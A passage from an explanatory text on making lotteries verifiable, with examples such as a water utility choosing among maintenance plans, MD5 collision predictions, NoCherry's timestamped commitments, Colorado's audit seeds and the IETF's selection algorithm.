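*Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2007) showed how someone could publish a file's hash and still choose later which file to reveal. On 30 November 2007, the three cryptographers announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the winner. They said they would keep the prediction secret to avoid influencing voters, but they published its hash, calculated with MD5, a function widely used at the time. On the same page, they explained that they had made twelve PDF files with that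 hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama and Paris Hilton. After the election, they could have shown the file with the right name and discarded the others.

A *collision* is two inputs with the same hash. MD5 processes a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. The researchers could take two files with any beginnings and calculate extra bytes for each that made the two states match. If the files were identical from there on, they ended with the same hash. The researchers hid the extra bytes in an image inside each PDF. They joined the files in pairs and then joined the resulting groups until all twelve files had the same hash, which required eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and one PC, whereas the team's earlier method had needed thousands of PCs for months.

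A utility that used MD5 could prepare 12 lists with plan 7 in a different position on each, which would raise its chance of winning from 5 to 60 per cent. With 20 lists, plan 7 would be certain to win. That would take 19 collisions, or less than 38 days on the equipment from 2007.

Relying parties would find this difficult to detect. Each PDF contained only one candidate's name, so someone who examined one file could not tell that the others existed. A digital signature would not help either. Stevens and colleagues published one signature that was valid for all twelve files, because the method signed their shared hash.

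The committer has an advantage over an outsider because it writes every version of the list itself and needs only two whose hashes match. With an ideal hash of ℓ bits, finding such a pair takes about 2^(ℓ/2) attempts, while matching somebody else's hash takes about 2^ℓ. Silva and colleagues recommend a security level of at least 128 bits and name the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, as suitable. Shortening the hash for convenience would undo this protection. If the utility printed only the first eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, it could find two lists that share those digits after roughly 80,000 attempts.

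### Publishing the plans or only their hashes

The IETF publishes its full list of volunteers, and Eastlake advises doing so early enough to settle disputes about who belongs in the pool. Publishing the plans in full would also let outsiders examine their contents. A fire officer reading plan 7 might notice that both pumping stations stop in the same week. The utility could then add hydrants to the specification and verify all the plans again before the freeze. Outside review could remove a dangerous plan altogether, which is the strongest reason to publish in full.

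Publishing only a hash protects the timetable from saboteurs, but it prevents outsiders from seeing the plans and objecting to them. The committer can also refuse to open the commitment later. Kroll and colleagues add that a committer might publish a fake commitment that nobody could open, and that an observer could not tell this from a refusal to open a real one. A public manifest still reveals some information about a hidden list, including the number of plans and any descriptive labels.

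If the utility opens only the winner, it could also put plan 7 in all 20 positions, with a different salt for each copy. The 20 values in the manifest would look unrelated, and plan 7 would win with a valid opening whatever the seed. At least one party outside the utility therefore needs to see the whole list.

A reasonable compromise is to show all 20 plans in confidence to the regulator and the fire service before the freeze, and to publish the manifest for everyone else. The officials can then object in time and confirm that the plans are different. After the draw, if the utility also gives them the salts, they can check that the list they saw matches the manifest. The public can check the winner but has to rely on the officials for the other 19.

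*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, could reduce this reliance. In the scheme proposed by Kroll and colleagues, a decision-maker commits separately to its rule, its inputs and its outcome, then proves that the rule turns those inputs into that outcome. The utility could in principle prove that the verifier named in the manifest accepts all 20 hidden plans and that no two are the same. Karamuk and colleagues judge zero-knowledge methods for auditing AI systems to be far more resource-intensive than opening a sample, and these methods still need a binding commitment to the data.

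### Showing different lists to different people

Binding prevents a committer from opening one commitment in two ways, but not from making two commitments. The utility could give the regulator a list with plan 7 in position 7 and the fire service one with plan 7 in position 13. If the seed selected position 13, the utility would show the press the fire service's version, and a journalist who checked it would find nothing wrong. Two such lists double plan 7's chance of selection to 10 per cent, and 20 lists, each with plan 7 in a different position, make its selection certain.

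One remedy is to have the relying parties sign the list themselves. The court-assignment tool works this way. Silva and colleagues developed it after Brazil's Supreme Court, which distributes cases by computer, had repeatedly refused requests for details of its software. In their protocol, the interested parties, such as the defence lawyer, the prosecutor and the judge, produce the random number by commit-reveal. Each party *j* commits to a secret share of it, using a random mask as the salt, by calculating

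$$C_j = H(\text{Draw},\ \text{mask}_j,\ \text{share}_j)$$

"Draw" stands for the draw's unique identifier, the participants, and the eligible candidates in a fixed order. The party signs this and C_j together and sends everything to the others, who check the signature before revealing their own shares.

This ties each party's random number to one version of the list. If the utility gave the regulator a list with plans 7 and 13 swapped, the regulator's signed copy would differ from the fire service's, and the draw would stop. The identifier also prevents anyone from reusing an old commitment in a new draw. However, if every participant colludes, they can rig the result and make the draw look fair to auditors, so Silva and colleagues suggest including parties with opposing interests.

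The protocol still doesn't prevent a participant from sending one signed commitment to some of its peers and a different one to the rest, but if the recipients compare them, the two signatures prove who did it. A server that relays the messages could also conspire with a participant to show auditors a different commitment, so auditors should check the server's records against what the participants received.

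Members of the public rarely have a way to compare what they received. An *append-only log* gives them one place to look. It is a public record to which the operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes such logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can search a log for certificates that an issuer shouldn't have granted, and software is eventually meant to reject certificates that appear in no log. Relying parties could likewise reject any draw whose commitment is missing from an agreed log, and search the log for other commitments with the same draw identifier. A utility with 20 lists would then have to log all of them publicly or give up 19.

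The log's operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root. A short series of hashes can prove that a commitment is in the tree, and another can prove that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator might show different trees to different people, so readers need to compare signed roots. Comparing roots is much easier than comparing lists, because a single root covers every draw in the log.

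NoCherry uses several independent servers instead of a public log. Each server should refuse a second commitment under the same name and publish a list of the commitments it has accepted. A relying party cannot tell from one server's receipt whether that server has left something off its list. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that a public log would make such omissions detectable. Without one, the relying party must name the servers in advance, demand a receipt from each, and trust that at least one is honest.

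## Proving that the list came before the seed

A commitment fixes what is on the list, but the date written in it may be false. The utility could wait for Friday's seed, arrange the plans to suit it, and put Monday's date in the manifest. Every hash and signature would still be correct. Relying parties therefore need separate evidence of when the list existed.

### Two kinds of evidence about time

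A *timestamp* shows that data existed by a certain time. For example, a postmark on a sealed letter shows that the letter existed by that day, though its author may have written it years earlier. Including a fresh random value in the data shows that someone completed the data no earlier than the time the value was generated, just as a photograph of a person holding today's newspaper shows that it was taken no earlier than today.

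The list needs a timestamp showing that it existed by some time t₁, and the seed needs evidence that nobody could have known it before some time t₂. If t₁ < t₂, the list existed before anyone could know the seed, and it doesn't matter how long before the draw the utility wrote its plans. If somebody knew the seed before the utility fixed the list, the utility could have arranged the list around it.

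Freshness evidence for the list would not help. Including Monday's beacon value in the manifest would prove only that the utility finished the manifest after that value appeared, which would also be true if it finished on Friday afternoon. A beacon round's number proves even less. The schedule is public, as Karamuk and colleagues point out, so anyone can write down a round number at any time.

For the audit of Pennsylvania's November 2026 election, ten employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). The resulting 20-digit number determined which batches of ballots the counties would count by hand. Viewers could see that the number was new, but not when the counties had fixed their lists of batches. If an official had read out a hash of those lists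 before the first roll, the recording would also have shown that the lists came first.

### Whom to trust for the time

A regulator who receives the utility's commitment on Monday needs no other timestamp. But the fire service would have to trust the regulator about the date, so the utility needs a timestamp from a source that both accept.

One option is a timestamping authority. The utility sends it the commitment, and the authority adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The IETF published a protocol for such services, RFC 3161, in 2001. Anyone relying on the timestamp must trust the authority's clock, its protection of its signing key, and its honesty, because the signature proves who stated the time but not that the time was right.

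Another option is to place the hash in a public ledger. OpenTimestamps, which Peter Todd announced in 2016, does this with Bitcoin. Each block of the ledger contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone who wanted to backdate an entry would have to redo an old block and all the later ones. Anyone relying on the timestamp has to trust that nobody has enough computing power to do so. The timestamps are also rather coarse, because Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes. They are precise enough if the seed is due days after the list is published, but not if it is due ten seconds after.

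The utility could also register the commitment with several independent servers, as NoCherry does for audits of private datasets. Anyone relying on the commitment would then need to trust only that at least one server is honest.

### How NoCherry dates a commitment

The utility's manager hopes the draw will pick plan 7. In NoCherry, the committer is a data holder being audited, and the draw decides which items the auditor inspects, so a dishonest committer hopes the draw will miss its bad items. Despite these opposite aims, both would benefit from finishing the list after the seed appears.

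If a private test for AI models has 1,000 questions, ten of them faulty, an audit that reveals 100 at random has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one faulty question. NoCherry mixes the commitment's hash into the draw, so changing a single salt produces a completely different sample. A data holder who already knew the beacon value could keep changing salts until the sample missed all ten, which would take about three tries on average. Karamuk and colleagues needed less than 0.3 seconds on a laptop to commit to and sign a list of 100,000 items, so the data holder could rig the audit about a second after learning the beacon value.

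The protocol prevents this as follows.

1. The committer signs its commitment and sends it to all the servers at once. They receive hashes, not the items themselves.
2. Each server checks the signature and records the time of arrival from its own clock.
3. The servers wait for a particular value from the beacon. NoCherry uses a League of Entropy network called quicknet, which issues a value every three seconds.
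4. Each server calculates which items the value selects and returns a signed *receipt*. The receipt contains the commitment, the time of arrival, the beacon value with its proof, and the selection.
5. The committer reveals the selected items and their salts. Anyone who has these and the receipts can check the dates and repeat the calculations.

Checking a receipt doesn't require contacting the server, so the evidence remains usable if the server closes down. But a relying party has to go online to find out whether the committer registered an earlier draw and abandoned it.

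### The anchor rule

The servers don't communicate with one another. If each used the first beacon value published after it received the commitment, a commitment could reach one server just before a new value was published and another just after. The two servers would then select different items, and the committer could show whichever sample it preferred.

To prevent this, the committer includes an *anchor round* in the signed commitment. This is the number *a* of the beacon's current round at the time of signing, and every server must make its selection with round *a* + 2. Let T(r) be the scheduled time of round *r*, and let t_reg be the time of arrival that the server records. The server accepts the commitment only if

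$$T(a) \;\le\; t_{\text{reg}} + \delta_{\text{skew}}$$

$$T(a+2) \;>\; t_{\text{reg}} + \delta_{\text{margin}}$$

Both δ values are one second. The condition on T(a) rejects an anchor in the future, because a committer could use one to keep a server waiting for as long as they liked. Security depends on the condition on T(a + 2), which rejects a commitment if the deciding value is already public or about to appear. A server that receives the commitment too late must not switch to a later round, because the servers could then disagree again.

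If round *a* is due at 12:00:00, round *a* + 2 is due at 12:00:06. A server accepts the commitment if its clock reads at least 11:59:59 but less than 12:00:05. The spare second at the end allows for a slow clock. If the clock is 0.8 seconds slow, a commitment that it records at 12:00:04.9 really arrived at 12:00:05.7, which is still before the seed. With a clock two seconds slow, the true time would be 12:00:06.9, and the committer could have seen the seed first. As long as no clock is wrong by more than δ_skew, the true time of arrival *t* satisfies

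$$t \;\le\; t_{\text{reg}} + \delta_{\text{skew}} \;\le\; t_{\text{reg}} + \delta_{\text{margin}} \;<\; T(a+2)$$

A committer who signs *x* seconds into a round has 5 − *x* seconds to reach every server, which is always between two and five seconds. If the rule used round *a* + 1 instead, the committer would have only 2 − *x* seconds, and anyone who signed during the last second of a round would be too late.

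The rule also requires that the beacon never release a value early. Karamuk and colleagues monitored two public relays, which pass the beacon's values on to users, for 240 rounds and never received a value ahead of schedule. These measurements show when the public could obtain the values, but they cannot rule out that enough of the beacon's members worked together to calculate one in advance.

### What the trials found

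Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor rule with three servers on a local testbed and the live beacon. In each trial, they sent one commitment to all three servers, with delays that spread the arrivals over up to three seconds.

Without an anchor, the servers split across two rounds in about σ/3 of the trials, where σ is the spread in seconds. This is the expected rate because a new value appears every three seconds and the first arrival can fall anywhere in that interval, so the chance that a value appears during the next σ seconds is σ/3. The servers split in 19 of 60 trials at a spread of one second and in all 60 at three seconds. Overall, they split in 211 of 420 trials, and in 208 of those splits the two rounds selected different items.

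With an anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions. All 807 used round *a* + 2, so servers that accepted the same commitment always used the same round. The acceptance rate was low mainly because the researchers deliberately waited between one and six seconds after choosing the anchor in two-thirds of these trials.

When the researchers asked a public relay for the latest round and submitted immediately, the servers accepted 70 per cent of submissions. The relay's answer was often out of date, giving the current round in only 297 of 490 requests. When the researchers also calculated the round from their own clock and used whichever was later, acceptance rose to 97 per cent.

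Relying parties need a receipt from every server they have named, so the share of trials in which all three servers accepted is more informative. That share was 56 per cent with the relay's answer and 90 per cent with the clock. All the failures with the clock occurred when the arrivals were at least 2.5 seconds apart. The clock's anchors were fresher, which also meant a longer wait for the deciding round. The median time to obtain a receipt was 4.2 seconds with the clock's anchors, 3.4 seconds with the relay's and 2.1 seconds with no anchor.

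These results are good evidence that the software follows the rule. They provide little evidence about whether a one-second margin is enough on the open internet, because a local testbed doesn't reproduce long-distance delays or clocks that drift apart. Karamuk and colleagues also sketch their security arguments without giving full proofs. They ran the trials with an earlier version of the protocol's data format, which had the same anchor rule. Nobody had yet used the current version in production.

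### Backdating

The anchor determines which beacon round the servers use, but it doesn't show when the committer made the list. A dishonest server could accept a list at 12:00:10, four seconds after the seed, and sign a receipt that gives the time as 12:00:04. The receipt would pass every check a relying party could make on it.

Relying parties require receipts from several servers so that a single dishonest server can't backdate a list. One honest server would reject the late list, leaving the committer without a complete set of receipts. But if all the required servers collude, backdating succeeds. Karamuk and colleagues assume that at least one server reports the time correctly, and acknowledge that this assumption is "close to the property one would like to prove".

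The servers' independence is more important than their number. If each of three servers had a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, all three would be dishonest once in 8,000 cases. Three servers run by one of the utility's contractors would give no more protection than one. Adding servers makes an honest draw more likely to fail, because any of them might reject the commitment or be offline.

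Karamuk and colleagues suggest two improvements for future versions. First, the committer could sign the beacon value of round *a* as well as its number, which would prove that the committer signed after that value appeared. This alone would not stop backdating, since a committer who knows the value of round *a* + 2 also knows the value of round *a*. The second improvement, an external timestamp, would be more useful because it would prove that the list existed before the deciding round even if every server gave false information.

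The timestamp would have to be accurate to within seconds, unless the draw used a later round. The utility has days to spare, so it could send the same commitment to the regulator, a timestamping authority, a public ledger and several servers. If relying parties required evidence from all of them, anyone backdating the list would have to get false evidence from each one.

### Ballots before dice in Colorado

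Election officials have used the same order of steps on a large scale. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count until there is strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. Colorado has run these audits since 2017.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires each county to upload two files and their hashes by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election. The *ballot manifest* lists every batch of ballots, how many cards it contains and where it is stored. The other file holds the *cast vote records*, which show how the machines read each card. Counties whose machines cannot export these records upload only the manifest and summary totals, but according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*, every county in the audit has machines that can.

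On the thirteenth day, the Secretary of State holds a public meeting to create the seed, with at least seven days' notice. Randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits. The office publishes the seed immediately and must name the selected ballots before midnight.

Both files have to be final before the dice roll. A county that could still edit its vote records afterwards could correct only the records for the selected ballots, and the audit would find no errors even if thousands of other records were wrong. Hashes cannot protect the paper ballots, so the rule also requires sealed containers, a log of everyone who has had custody of them, and a check of the seals when the auditors retrieve the ballots.

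The Colorado Secretary of State issued the *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) on 10 November, after the election of 4 November 2025. The Colorado Department of State reports that counties kept counting until 14 November and that the seed meeting took place on 17 November. *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), the department's announcement, describes 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the seed.

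The rule changed slightly at the end of that year. Under the amendments in the Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025), counties also upload an early set of vote records on election night, which helps officials estimate how many ballots they will need to audit. The final files are still due on day ten, and the dice roll is still on day thirteen. The clause on the seed moved from 25.2.2(i) to 25.2.2(j).

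The weak point is the evidence that the hashes came before the dice roll. Counties send their hashes to the Secretary of State's office, which also organises the roll, and Rule 25 does not require the office to publish them beforehand. Outsiders who rely on the rule alone must trust the office not to accept a revised file from a county after the roll. A single dishonest server poses the same risk, and publishing all the hashes on day ten would largely remove it. The rule also lets the Secretary of State change any of the audit's requirements by order.

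Colorado leaves time to act on a failed check. After the November 2026 election, county boards certified their results only once the audit was complete, and the state certified on 27 November, as reported in KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026). Likewise, the utility should not stop any pumps until relying parties have checked the dates and the calculation.

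### Uses in AI evaluation

People who test AI models have a practical reason to commit to a list of questions before drawing from it. Published test questions may end up in training data, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of questions they cannot see. Revealing a random sample is a compromise, as long as the test's owner cannot choose the sample.

The PeerBench position paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, argues for supervised, community-governed testing of AI models. It outlines the kind of audit that Karamuk and colleagues then built. They plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark in which several independent institutions each hold private test cases. The institutions will commit to the cases and the generated responses, and the beacon's output will determine which ones they must reveal. No measurements from this project are available yet.

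TRUCE, an earlier system, also commits to each test item, but the auditor chooses which ones to open. Nobody else can check that the auditor chose at random, so TRUCE fixes the list but has no publicly verifiable seed. *Who verifies the benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies commit-reveal to language models used as judges but, according to Karamuk and colleagues, doesn't use a beacon to select private data for inspection.

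These projects concern evaluating AI models, not choosing a plan for an AI system to carry out. A lottery among plans justifies stronger evidence of when the list was fixed than most benchmarks need, because the utility stops both pumping stations if the draw selects plan 7, while a faulty test question that an audit misses makes a model's score a little less reliable.

### How long to wait between the list and the seed

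The wait must be longer than the commitment's delivery time, the largest likely clock error and the timestamp's imprecision combined. A few seconds can be enough if only machines are involved, but people need days to read the list and object to it.

| Procedure | List final | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| NoCherry | Up to one second before the seed | A beacon value at a fixed time |
| Colorado audit, 2025 | 14 November | 17 November |
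| IETF committee, 2025 | Challenges closed on 7 July | Lotteries on 8 and 9 July |

The organiser should announce the closing date and the date of the draw before collecting any candidates. An organiser who could choose the day of the draw afterwards could look through several days' values for a convenient one. *Simple Random Candidate Selection* (Hoffman, 2023), an expired proposal for choosing people by lot, has the administrator first announce the closing date, a later date for the seed, and the source of the seed, and then publish the names on the closing date.

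The utility has to take objections before the freeze, because the list cannot change afterward. It could show its draft list to the regulator and the fire service on Monday and accept objections until Thursday afternoon. It would then freeze the final list and obtain its timestamps that evening, well before the seed arrived at noon on Friday. If the fire service noticed the hydrants, and the plans then had to be verified again, the utility could postpone the draw, but it would have to announce a new seed before Friday's value appeared.

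A longer wait has drawbacks. A pump may break down after the freeze, leaving the utility with a plan that no longer fits the network, and anyone who wants to tamper with the source of the seed has more time to prepare. For an annual maintenance schedule, a delay of several days is still worthwhile if it allows a proper review. An AI system that reroutes water around a burst main can probably wait four seconds for a receipt, but it cannot wait for a fire officer to read 20 plans. In that case, the officer has to raise the problem of the hydrants when the utility writes the safety specification.

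## From the seed to the chosen plan

Once the beacon has issued the seed, nobody should have a decision left to make. *Randomness Beacon Applications* (Brandão, 2021), a poster linked to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) beacon, points out that public auditing needs both randomness and a precisely specified deterministic process, one that always turns the same input into the same output. Software often does not meet this requirement. Kroll and colleagues mention a program that bases a random choice on how long it has been running, which depends on what else the computer is doing, so nobody can repeat the run. They propose computing every random value from one recorded seed.

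### The IETF's algorithm

The utility's formula (divide by 20, take the remainder, add 1) is deterministic, but it doesn't specify how to turn several lottery results into one number. In RFC 3797, Eastlake shows how to do this with an invented example that has 25 numbered volunteers and three sources: a four-digit lottery number, the winning horses at a racetrack, and a lottery with six numbers.

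1. Write each value as a decimal number without leading zeros, followed by a full stop.
2. Sort the values within each source from smallest to largest, join them, and add a slash. Sorting is necessary because some reports give lottery numbers in the order of the draw and others in numerical order.
3. Join the sources in the order announced beforehand. The result is the key string `9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./`.
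4. Add two zero bytes at each end and hash the string with MD5. This gives 990DD0A5692A029A98B5E01AA28F3459 in hexadecimal, which counts as one very large whole number.
5. Divide that number by 25. The remainder is 16, and adding 1 gives entry 17, a volunteer called Lee.

To choose the next person, the organiser replaces the zero bytes with a counter set to 1, hashes again, and divides by 24, because only 24 people are left. The position now refers to the list without Lee.

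| Draw | Divisor | Remainder | Position among those left | Entry on the original list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 16 | 17 | 17 (Lee) |
| 2 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 7 (Doc) |
| 3 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 2 (Mary) |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 16 (Charity) |
| 11 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 22 (Sloth) |

Eastlake specifies that the hash is a "big-endian" number, with the most significant byte first. A program that read the same 16 bytes in the opposite order would get a remainder of 1 and choose Mary instead of Lee.

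The committee needs ten members, but Eastlake continues the calculation to 16 names. The extra names are alternates in a fixed order, so if one of the ten drops out, the next name, Sloth, takes the place without another draw. In July 2026 the committee's chair, Mishra, published more than ten positions from a pool of 168 volunteers, then took the first ten people allowed under the rule that no more than two members may share an affiliation. The utility could also compute an order for all 20 plans, in case a pump breaks down and makes the winning plan impossible. The manifest would have to state exactly when an alternate may replace the winner.

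Eastlake chose MD5 in 2004, and the values Mishra published in 2026 still have the 32 hexadecimal digits of an MD5 hash. The collisions that let one hash stand for twelve predictions are much less of a threat here, because the lotteries determine the input and an attacker cannot prepare two versions of it. Still, a new procedure has no reason to use MD5. Eastlake's unfinished 2024 draft replaces it with HMAC-SHA-256, a standard way of hashing a message with a key, and keeps the division and remainder. The draft has expired, and the text of its worked example still refers to MD5 in one place.

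### Why a remainder can favour some plans

Suppose the utility takes a single random byte, which has 256 equally likely values, and divides it by 20. Since 256 is 12 × 20 + 16, the remainders 0 to 15 each occur 13 times and the remainders 16 to 19 only 12 times. Plans 1 to 16 therefore each have a chance of 13/256, or 5.08 per cent, and plans 17 to 20 each have 12/256, or 4.69 per cent. A committer who wanted plan 7 to win would have no reason to move it, because it is already among the 16 plans with the higher chance.

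The bias grows as the list approaches the number of possible values. With 200 plans and one byte, the first 56 plans would each have a chance of 2/256 and the other 144 only 1/256, so a committer could double a plan's chance by putting it among the first 56.

*Rejection sampling* removes the bias. The utility uses the byte only if it is below 240, the largest multiple of 20 below 256, and otherwise discards it and takes another. Each remainder then corresponds to 12 of the 240 usable values, so every plan has a 1 in 20 chance. On average, one byte in 16 is discarded. The replacement byte must come from the same seed by a fixed rule, such as hashing the seed with a counter. If the committer could choose where to get the replacement, it could influence the result whenever the first byte was 240 or more.

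A longer hash makes the bias negligible even without rejection sampling. With the 128 bits of MD5, the first 16 plans are still more likely than the last four, but only by 1 in 2¹²⁸, which Eastlake reasonably ignores. Karamuk and colleagues use rejection sampling anyway when NoCherry selects a fixed number of items, and they do all the arithmetic with whole numbers. Using whole numbers is a sensible precaution because two programs that round a decimal fraction differently could choose different plans.

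### Choosing by position or by rank

Hoffman proposes a method that doesn't require numbering the candidates. The organiser adds the public random string to the end of each candidate's name, hashes the result with SHA-256, and sorts the hashes from highest to lowest. The candidate with the highest hash wins, and the rest are alternates in order. In Hoffman's example, the string is the closing value of the FTSE 100 index, so "Bob Dylan" becomes "Bob Dylan7623.10" before hashing. Each of *n* candidates has a 1/*n* chance of winning, because each hash is equally likely to be the highest.

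With this method, the order of the list has no effect, so swapping the numbers of plans 7 and 13 would not change the result. The exact text of each entry does matter, because even an extra space in a name changes its hash. Hoffman therefore makes the organiser responsible for approving every name before it enters the pool.

That safeguard is weaker for plans than for people. Hoffman estimates that a candidate with wide choice over their name might gain up to 0.1 per cent when the random string is as short as a share index. The writer of a maintenance schedule can change a comma, a file name or a salt as often as they like. If only 1,000 seeds were possible, a committer could try a million versions of plan 7 and would probably find one that wins under more than 80 of the seeds, raising its chance from 5 per cent to over 8. With a 256-bit beacon value, there are far too many possible seeds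 for this to work.

Ranking also makes long lists harder to check. To confirm that one plan out of 100,000 has the highest hash, a relying party needs all 100,000 entries. If the rule instead selects a position, such as 61,204, the party needs only that entry and the 17 hashes that connect it to the Merkle root. For 20 plans, either method is practical.

### One beacon value for several draws

Ten utilities might each list 20 plans and use the same beacon value at noon on Friday. If they all divide it by 20, they all choose the same position. If each has a dangerous plan in position 7, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten carry out a dangerous plan; otherwise, none does. With separate draws, at least one utility would carry out a dangerous plan 40 per cent of the time, but the chance that all ten would do so is about 1 in 10 trillion. The expected number of dangerous plans carried out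 is 0.5 in both cases, but ten fires without enough water in the same week are much harder to handle than one.

The solution is to hash the beacon value together with the list. Karamuk and colleagues attribute the construction to NIST, which describes publishing a statement S, waiting for a later beacon value R, and using Hash(S ‖ R) as the seed. In NoCherry, the statement is the commitment. Write h_c for the commitment's hash and ρ for the beacon value. The seed for one particular list is

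$$\sigma = \text{HMAC-SHA256}_{\rho}(\text{tag} \,\|\, h_c)$$

where ρ serves as the key and the tag is a fixed label. The utility can then compute its choice in three steps.

1. Calculate HMAC-SHA256 of a counter, starting at 0, with σ as the key, and read the first eight bytes as a whole number *v* between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1.
2. If *v* is 2⁶⁴ − 16 or more, increase the counter by 1 and repeat. This almost never happens.
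3. Divide *v* by 20, take the remainder and add 1.

Any difference between two lists, even a single salt, now leads to unrelated seeds.

Separate seeds also close a loophole that Kroll and colleagues describe. Suppose the utility has three decisions to make on Friday, each from a list of 20 options, and takes the random values for all three in sequence from one seed. The values select positions 13, 7 and 4. If the maintenance schedule is decided first, the utility carries out plan 13. But the manager, who wants plan 7, can calculate all three values as soon as the seed appears and decide the maintenance schedule second. This works even though the seed is genuine, the list is unchanged and each calculation is correct. Being able to reorder three decisions raises the manager's chance of getting plan 7 from 5 per cent to 14.3 per cent, and with ten decisions the chance is 40 per cent.

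Kroll and colleagues advise requiring the decision-maker to take decisions in a set order or commit to the order before anyone chooses the seed. They also recommend mixing into each seed an identifier that the decision-maker cannot control, such as a person's social security number. If every list has its own σ, and the identifier in its manifest ties it to one decision, the order of decisions no longer affects the result.

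### Plans with unequal chances

Some lotteries should favour certain plans, as a quantilizer favours actions that are common in its base distribution. The simplest way is to give those plans more entries. Hoffman describes a legislature that chooses a leading party by weighted lot from an Orange party with 27 members, a Yellow party with 20 and a Green party with 7. The organiser enters "Orange1" to "Orange27" and does the same for the other parties, which gives the Orange party 27 chances in 54. The entries need numbers because identical names would have the same hash and count as one entry.

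Weights are rarely such convenient whole numbers. The problem is particularly difficult for organisers of citizens' assemblies, who must choose a panel from a pool of volunteers while meeting quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. Recent algorithms calculate a probability for each of many possible panels to make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. A computer then picks the panel out of sight, so an observer cannot confirm that a given volunteer had any chance.

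In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia convert these probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. A panel with a probability of 0.012 would appear 12 times on the list. The organisers publish the list in anonymised form and draw one ball for each digit of the winning number. Anyone can work out a volunteer's chance by counting the panels that include them. The organisers of a citizens' assembly in Michigan used a lottery of this kind in 2020.

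The conversion requires rounding, because every probability must become a multiple of 1/1,000. For a list of single plans, the utility can round each weight up or down so that the total stays at 1,000 and no plan's chance changes by as much as 0.001. Panels are harder because each volunteer may sit on many of them, and the errors can add up. Flanigan and colleagues tested their methods on 11 real pools from seven organisations. With the best method, the chance of the least likely volunteer fell by at most 0.0021, so a chance of 5 per cent would have become 4.79 per cent at worst. Two faster methods reduced it by up to 0.0066 and 0.0091. A longer list reduces the error, and each extra ball makes the list ten times as long.

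These methods need an explicit list of probabilities, which an AI system that generates plans one at a time may not have. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) address the same problem in *Maximally Random Sortition*, for an algorithm that can sample panels but cannot list all their probabilities. They suggest drawing *m* panels independently, numbering them, and picking one uniformly at random. The result has the same distribution as a single sample, but the chances that spectators can count from the list are less accurate than with Flanigan and colleagues' method, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m* rather than 1/*m*. For a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, they calculate that every volunteer's chance will be within 2.5 percentage points of its intended value, with at least 99 per cent probability.

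Sampling also adds a random step before the public draw. An organiser who draws the 10,000 panels in private could do so several times and publish the list in which a friend appears most often. Relying parties can rule this out only if the sampling has its own public seed, which nobody knew when the organiser fixed the pool and the software. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that, even without random sampling, spectators can see each volunteer's chance of selection but cannot tell whether these chances are the fairest possible. Some quotas make a volunteer almost certain to be chosen, which spectators cannot distinguish from favouritism.

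### The checks that relying parties run

A correct rule doesn't help if the organiser's computer doesn't follow it. Kroll and colleagues cite an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the system that controlled the draw and used information from it to buy winning tickets. Relying parties therefore have to repeat the calculation themselves. Karamuk and colleagues give a nine-point checklist for NoCherry. If the draw selected plan 13, a version for the utility would look like this.

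1. Hash the manifest, compare the result with the published commitment, and check the utility's signature.
2. Check the signature on every required timestamp or receipt, and confirm that each gives a time before the seed.
3. Confirm that the seed is genuine, by checking the beacon's proof or looking up the lottery results, and that it comes from the round or date named in the manifest.
4. Apply the rule in the manifest to the seed and confirm that the result is 13.
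5. Hash the file for plan 13 with its salt and confirm that the result is the thirteenth entry in the manifest.
6. Confirm that the verifier, safety specification and world model match their hashes in the manifest, and that this version of the verifier accepts plan 13.

For the fourth check, the relying party should use software that the utility didn't write, and test it beforehand on a published example such as Eastlake's. The calculation takes little time. When NoCherry selected a fixed number of items, Karamuk and colleagues could verify a receipt for 100,000 items, including the selection, in about 0.12 seconds on a laptop.

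Every check has to succeed. Karamuk and colleagues advise that if the data holder fails to reveal a selected item, it should be counted as failed, not as missing data. Likewise, a regulator who never receives the file for plan 13 should reject the draw. Eastlake requires a deadline for complaints, so that the result becomes final, and suggests allowing a week or so for people to repeat the calculation. Any member of the public can run the first four checks if the utility has published the manifest and the receipts. The last two require the plan itself, so only the regulator and the fire service can run them if the timetable has to stay secret.

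## Changing the list after the draw

All the checks on the water utility's draw confirm plan 13. The manager still wants plan 7 and can now argue that the list was wrong, perhaps because the staff left out a plan by mistake or because a certificate should be rechecked. Some of these complaints will be justified. But the seed is now public, so anyone who rules on them can work out which plan each correction would select.

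An *amendment* is any addition, removal, reordering or disqualification of plans after the freeze. Some amendments give complete control over the result, while others improve the odds only slightly.

### One entry more or less

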